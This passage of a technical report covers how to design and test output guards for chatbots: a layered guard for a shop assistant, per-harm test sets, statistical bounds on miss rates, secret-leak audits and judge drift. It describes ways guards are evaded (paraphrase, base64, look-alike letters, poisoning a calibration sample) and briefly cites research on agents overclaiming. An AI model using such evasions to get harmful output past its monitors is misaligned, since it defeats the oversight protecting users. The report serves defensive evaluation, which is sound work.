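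Sending a case to a person helps only if someone is available to review it. In Yang's experiment, GPT-5.5 asked for human review of 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those requests counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. An operator without overnight staff should use the higher figure at night, or hold the actions sent for review until morning.

A guard also needs to signal to the application when it has cut a reply short. Microsoft's content filter marks such replies with the code "content_filter", so a shop's website can display an explanation instead of half a sentence.

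### A layout for a customer-service assistant

Consider an online shop whose assistant answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to £200. The application gives the model only the logged-in customer's record, and a separate program holds the payment keys. The assistant streams its replies, so the guard holds back each sentence until it passes these checks:

| Order | Check | After a match or objection | If the check fails to run |
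|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact match with the shop's passwords and keys, after normalisation | Stop the reply. No judge can overrule this. | Hold the reply |
| 2 | Formats of card numbers and keys | Mask the match | Hold the reply |
| 3 | Formats of phone numbers, emails and addresses, followed by a lookup | Allow the customer's own details and the shop's public ones. Mask other customers' details. Send unknown ones to the large judge. | Mask the match |
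| 4 | Small judge or probe on every sentence | Send suspicious sentences to the large judge | Send the sentence to the large judge |
| 5 | Large judge, with the conversation and the shop's written policy | Mask personal details. Replace anything else with a prepared message. | Mask details found in step 3. Hold anything else for a person. |
| 6 | Lookup of any promise about refunds, prices or delivery | Replace a false promise with the official wording | Remove the promise and link to the policy |

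The small judge in step 4 can run alongside the first three checks. It also identifies promises for step 6. The assistant has no reason to print a full card number, even the customer's own, so the guard can mask every match in step 2 without calling a judge.

Suppose that step 3 finds 5,000 possible personal details in a million sentences, and the lookup settles 4,000 of them. If the small judge sends another 5% of all sentences to the large judge, the large judge reads about 51,000 sentences, roughly a twentieth of the total. The shop could lower the small judge's threshold if tests showed that it was missing too much, and the formula *c*₁ + *dc*₂ gives the extra cost.

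Here is how the guard would handle some possible outputs:

- The assistant confirms that a receipt has gone to the customer's own email address. The pattern finds the address, the lookup recognises it and the sentence goes through without the large judge.
- The assistant gives a neighbour's phone number as a delivery contact. The number isn't in the shop's records, so the large judge checks the conversation. If the customer supplied the number earlier, the judge allows it. If the judge times out, the guard masks the number.
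- The assistant writes, "Maybe try reading the size chart next time." No pattern matches, but the small judge finds the sentence suspicious. The large judge decides that it is rude, and the guard replaces it with a polite link to the chart.
- The assistant promises a refund within 90 days, but the shop allows 30. The small judge identifies a promise, the lookup finds the mistake and the guard inserts the correct period.

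Refund instructions go to the payment program rather than the customer, so they are checked differently. Ordinary software checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the amount is no more than the customer paid, and that the money will return to the original card. It sends requests above £200 to a member of staff. A learned judge can flag a refund that passes these rules for review, for example because the conversation suggests someone else is using the account, but it can't approve a refund that breaks them.

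## How can one tell whether a guard works?

The online shop would do better to test its guard with a separate set of outputs for each class of harm. If it instead sent the guard 1,000 harmful outputs and reported the single percentage caught, the result would depend heavily on which outputs it chose. A guard that never recognises a paraphrased memo would score well on a test made up mostly of card numbers.

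### A test set for each kind of harm

The tester starts with a complete harmful output and changes one property at a time. One copy has a disguise that normalisation should remove, another has different wording, and a third contains only part of the original. Each type of copy gets its own cell in the plan, and harmless twins go in a separate column:

| Class | Complete | Normalisable | Reworded | Partial | Harmless twin |
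|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Known strings | A stored 16-character key | The key with spaces between characters | – | Eight of its characters | None, if the key is random |
| 2. Fixed formats | A card number | The number in wide digits | – | Its last four digits | A listed test number |
| 3. Formats that depend on context | "She was born on 14 March 1988" | The date in wide digits | "She turned 38 yesterday" | Her birth month and year | The date of a concert |
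| 4. Known content | A sentence from the factory memo | The sentence with look-alike letters | "Leeds has until spring" | "One plant will close" | Boilerplate that also appears in public documents |
| 5. Harm in the meaning | Dangerous instructions | The instructions in base64 | The same steps in other words | Half of the steps | A safety lesson with the same vocabulary |
| 6. Outside facts | A false promise of a refund | The promise with look-alike letters | The promise in other words | A hint that a refund is likely | The same promise where the policy allows it |

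The dashes mark cells with nothing to test, since a reworded key no longer works. Changing one property at a time makes a miss easier to explain. If the guard misses a shortened paraphrase of the memo, the tester can't tell whether the shortening or the paraphrasing caused the miss.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes a way to test a learned judge on reworded responses. Software generates several paraphrases of each response and removes any that changed the meaning. The tester then counts how often the judge's verdict changes between paraphrases of the same response.

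The tester should give test outputs directly to the guard. If the tester asks the chatbot for harmful text instead, the chatbot may refuse because of its own training, and the guard can get credit for the refusal. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one system refused 91 of 100 harmful requests although its guard had blocked none of them.

People also need to check that the test data is labelled correctly. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls among the examples labelled benign. The detector flagged the request, and the test counted this as a false alarm.

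### One threshold and many recall figures

Recall depends on the threshold, so the tester should set the threshold on ordinary traffic before measuring recall. If the company accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, the tester can score 1,000 harmless replies and set the threshold so that the judge flags ten. At a rate of 0.1%, a single reply out of 1,000 would determine the threshold, so 10,000 replies would be safer.

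The tester should leave harmless twins out of this sample and report the false-positive rate on them separately, because they are far more common in the test than in real traffic.

With the threshold fixed, the tester measures recall in each cell. These invented results are for a guard with a low false-positive rate:

| Cell | Harmful outputs | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored keys, complete | 400 | 398 | 99.5% |
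| Stored keys, normalisable | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Stored keys, partial | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Memo, complete | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| Memo, reworded | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Abusive messages, complete | 110 | 94 | 85% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

A buyer who saw only the 92% would not expect 38 of the 40 paraphrases to get through. Giving each cell equal weight lowers the average to 77%, but the buyer still couldn't see the problem from that figure.

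Real guards can be almost as uneven. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), with false positives limited to 10%, Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of harmful tasks that users had split into smaller ones, but only 49% of prompt injections. The REDACT study scored full details and partial mentions separately, which showed how badly Presidio did on partial mentions.

### What a clean result proves

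Suppose the company improves the guard, and it now catches all 40 paraphrases. It might still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 40 trials, the approximation gives 7.5% and the exact formula 7.2%, so the guard could still be missing one paraphrase in 14.

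Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to tests of AI models. No failures in 520 trials gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. A bound of 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. A model that fails once in 1,000 times has a 59% chance of getting through a 520-prompt test without a failure.

The test plan above has 22 cells of harmful outputs, so showing a miss rate below 1% in every cell would take about 6,600 outputs, even if the guard caught them all. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so at least one of the 22 could easily be wrong. To be 95% confident in all 22 together, the tester needs a bound of about 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*, which doubles the number of outputs required.

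A report of "0% missed" means little without the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes this point about AI companies' published evaluations. No misses in 20 trials is compatible with a miss rate as high as 14%, but with 3,000 trials that upper limit falls to 0.1%.

The formula also requires independent trials. If the tester writes 30 sentences and paraphrases each one ten times, the guard will probably do similarly well on all ten versions of a sentence. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each sentence and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 paraphrases count as about 158 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. The correction is approximate, but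 reporting the paraphrases as 300 independent trials would be misleading.

Even a large test can bound a guard's error rate only for outputs like those tested. A guard tested only in English could miss every harmful output in Welsh. Kaur found that the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to a sample of real users' queries. The benchmarks might resemble real attacks more closely than they resemble those queries, which came from ordinary use.

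Attackers look for inputs the guard misses and learn from each attempt, rather than choosing inputs at random. Kaur therefore counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if the expert tries 100 prompts.

A test plan can't include a kind of failure that nobody has thought of, but reviewers can estimate how common such failures are. The standard way is to count the kinds they have seen exactly once and divide by the number of outputs they have read. If they read 3,000 random outputs and find three such kinds, roughly one new output in 1,000 should contain a kind they haven't seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper bounds on this probability that stay valid no matter how often the tester checks them.

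### How a search can miss a rare leak

Measuring how much a limited test misses requires knowing the right answer. Feng and Stiller found it by planting secrets in models and trying every prompt on a fixed list. They trained six versions of two Qwen models, each with eight secret access codes, and trained them to refuse requests for the codes. The list for each code had 4,096 prompts, covering every combination of eight options for each of four parts.

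In 30 of the 48 pairs of a secret and a model version, the model leaked the secret in response to at least one prompt. An auditor who checked 256 random prompts for each of those 30 pairs would be expected to find no leak in 41.06% of them, or about 12 pairs.

Most of these misses came from 13 pairs in which at most seven prompts caused a leak. If only one of 4,096 prompts causes a leak, an auditor who checks 256 has a one in 16 chance of finding it, and would have to check 3,892 for a 95% chance. An auditor who finds no leak in 256 prompts can be 95% confident only that the full list has no more than 46 leaking prompts.

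One method of choosing prompts favoured those similar to prompts that had already leaked. It found about 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with an expected 6% for random selection, but it found nothing for about 43% of the leaking pairs. The method has no leaks to compare prompts with until it finds the first one, so it mostly helped find more leaks in models that the auditor already knew were unsafe.

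Testing every prompt on the list doesn't show what prompts outside it would do. A separate search that could generate new prompts extracted one code that had not leaked when the researchers ran all 4,096 prompts one at a time. The same code leaked once when they ran the list in batches of eight, so how the software runs a model can also change the result. These tests used models without output guards, but an auditor looking for a guard's rare misses has the same problem.

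### Why the absence of leaks is hard to certify

Anyone can verify a reported leak by running the prompt and checking the output. But certifying that a model never leaks requires ruling out every permitted prompt, and the number of possible prompts multiplies with each extra word.

Feng and Stiller prove that this difference is more than a lack of good tools. For models in general, deciding whether a leak exists is NP-complete, so a proof that one exists can be checked quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. Certifying that no leak exists is co-NP-complete. Unless NP and co-NP are the same, which most computer scientists believe they are not, some safe models have no short, quickly checkable proof of safety.

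Certifying a guard is harder still if the model chooses its words at random and the operator accepts a small risk of leaks, because one leak doesn't show that a prompt leaks too often. The certifier has to work out, for every prompt, what share of the possible random choices would cause a leak.

The theorem doesn't rule out proofs for particular systems, and an output filter can make such a proof easy. Suppose a guard checks every output for the shop's password and replaces any match with a fixed safe message. No prompt can then get the complete password through, and proving this doesn't require testing any prompts. The guarantee holds only if every output passes through the filter and the software works correctly, and it covers only the forms of the password that the filter recognises.

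A learned judge in the same position gives a much weaker guarantee. Every output it flags is blocked, but it may fail to flag a harmful one.

### Changes that break patterns

A pattern can stop working when an issuer changes the format it uses. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that one type of access token would have a new format, with about 520 characters and containing dots. It warned that rules expecting exactly 36 letters and digits after the prefix "ghs_" might not match the new tokens. If an old rule matched only the beginning of a new token, the guard would mask that part and display the rest. In May, GitHub (2026) recommended a broader regular expression, and it revised that advice 11 days later.

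New kinds of key also keep appearing. GitHub's *Secret scanning pattern updates* (2026) lists 28 new detectors for 15 providers in one month. Its *Secret scanning updates* (2026) lists more from June, including several for GitLab. An operator who copied a set of rules in February and didn't update it would have had none of these detectors by summer.

Expanding to another country can have the same effect. A rule that matches "date of birth" beside a date won't find the Polish equivalent, and the new country's identity numbers may need their own patterns.

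Pattern checks suit regression tests, which rerun saved examples after every change to check that old behaviour still works. The checks are deterministic, so one run of each example is enough, and any changed result comes from a change in the rules or the software. The saved examples should include harmless strings that resemble harmful ones, since a pattern broadened to catch a new kind of key can also start flagging order numbers. GitHub first ran some of its new detectors in "observation mode" and released them generally only after validation (GitHub, 2026). An operator can similarly log a new rule's matches for a week before letting it block anything.

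### Changes that shift judges

Updating a model can change a guard's error rates even if the guard itself is unchanged. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the underlying model with a later version and kept the same probes and thresholds. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

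After one update, the probe instead flagged far fewer harmless prompts, but the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. It still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a test of ranking alone would not have revealed the drop.

An operator who has kept a sample of harmless prompts can fix this easily by scoring them with the new model and resetting the threshold. Doing so restored the false-positive rate in all nine tests in the study's first phase. The operator has to protect that sample, though. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of it with well-chosen harmful prompts, the reset probes caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

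Editing a judge's written policy also changes its verdicts, often more than the editor intended. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as it should. But adding irrelevant details, such as a version number, also changed 2.5% to 10.5%. GPT-5.6-sol, a larger judge, changed its verdicts no more often when the policy was reworded than when it was rerun with the same policy, but those reruns still disagreed 6.3% of the time.

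### Repeated runs and human labels

Because a judge's verdict can vary between runs, testing it once per example isn't enough. If a judge flags a harmful output 80% of the time, a single run will usually make it look reliable on that output, but five runs have a 67% chance of producing at least one disagreement. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends at least five runs, and found that the share of changed verdicts ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% depending on the judge and the test. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1% of 774 cases. Neither study tested safety guards, so operators should measure how often their own guards' verdicts change.

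Repeated runs don't replace additional examples. Running 40 paraphrases five times gives 200 verdicts, but *n* in the 3/*n* formula is still 40. A judge can also give the same wrong answer every time, which only a comparison with human labels will reveal. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges' consistency varies with the criterion and the language, so people should label examples from every cell and every language the chatbot uses.

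Human labels also help an operator estimate how much harmful output the chatbot produces. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses examples labelled by both people and the judge to estimate the judge's error rates. If the judge flags a share *F* of all outputs, and has recall *R* and false-positive rate *f*, the true share of harmful outputs is

(*F* − *f*) / (*R* − *f*)

In the invented example near the start of this report, a guard with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flagged 1.79% of 10,000 outputs. The formula gives a harmful share of (0.0179 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 1%, which matches the 100 harmful outputs. Using the flag rate as the estimate would have overstated that share by 79%.

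The correction works only if the error rates still apply. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of error rates for two different models can make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence. A company that replaces its chatbot's model should therefore have people label a sample of the new model's outputs before comparing the two models.
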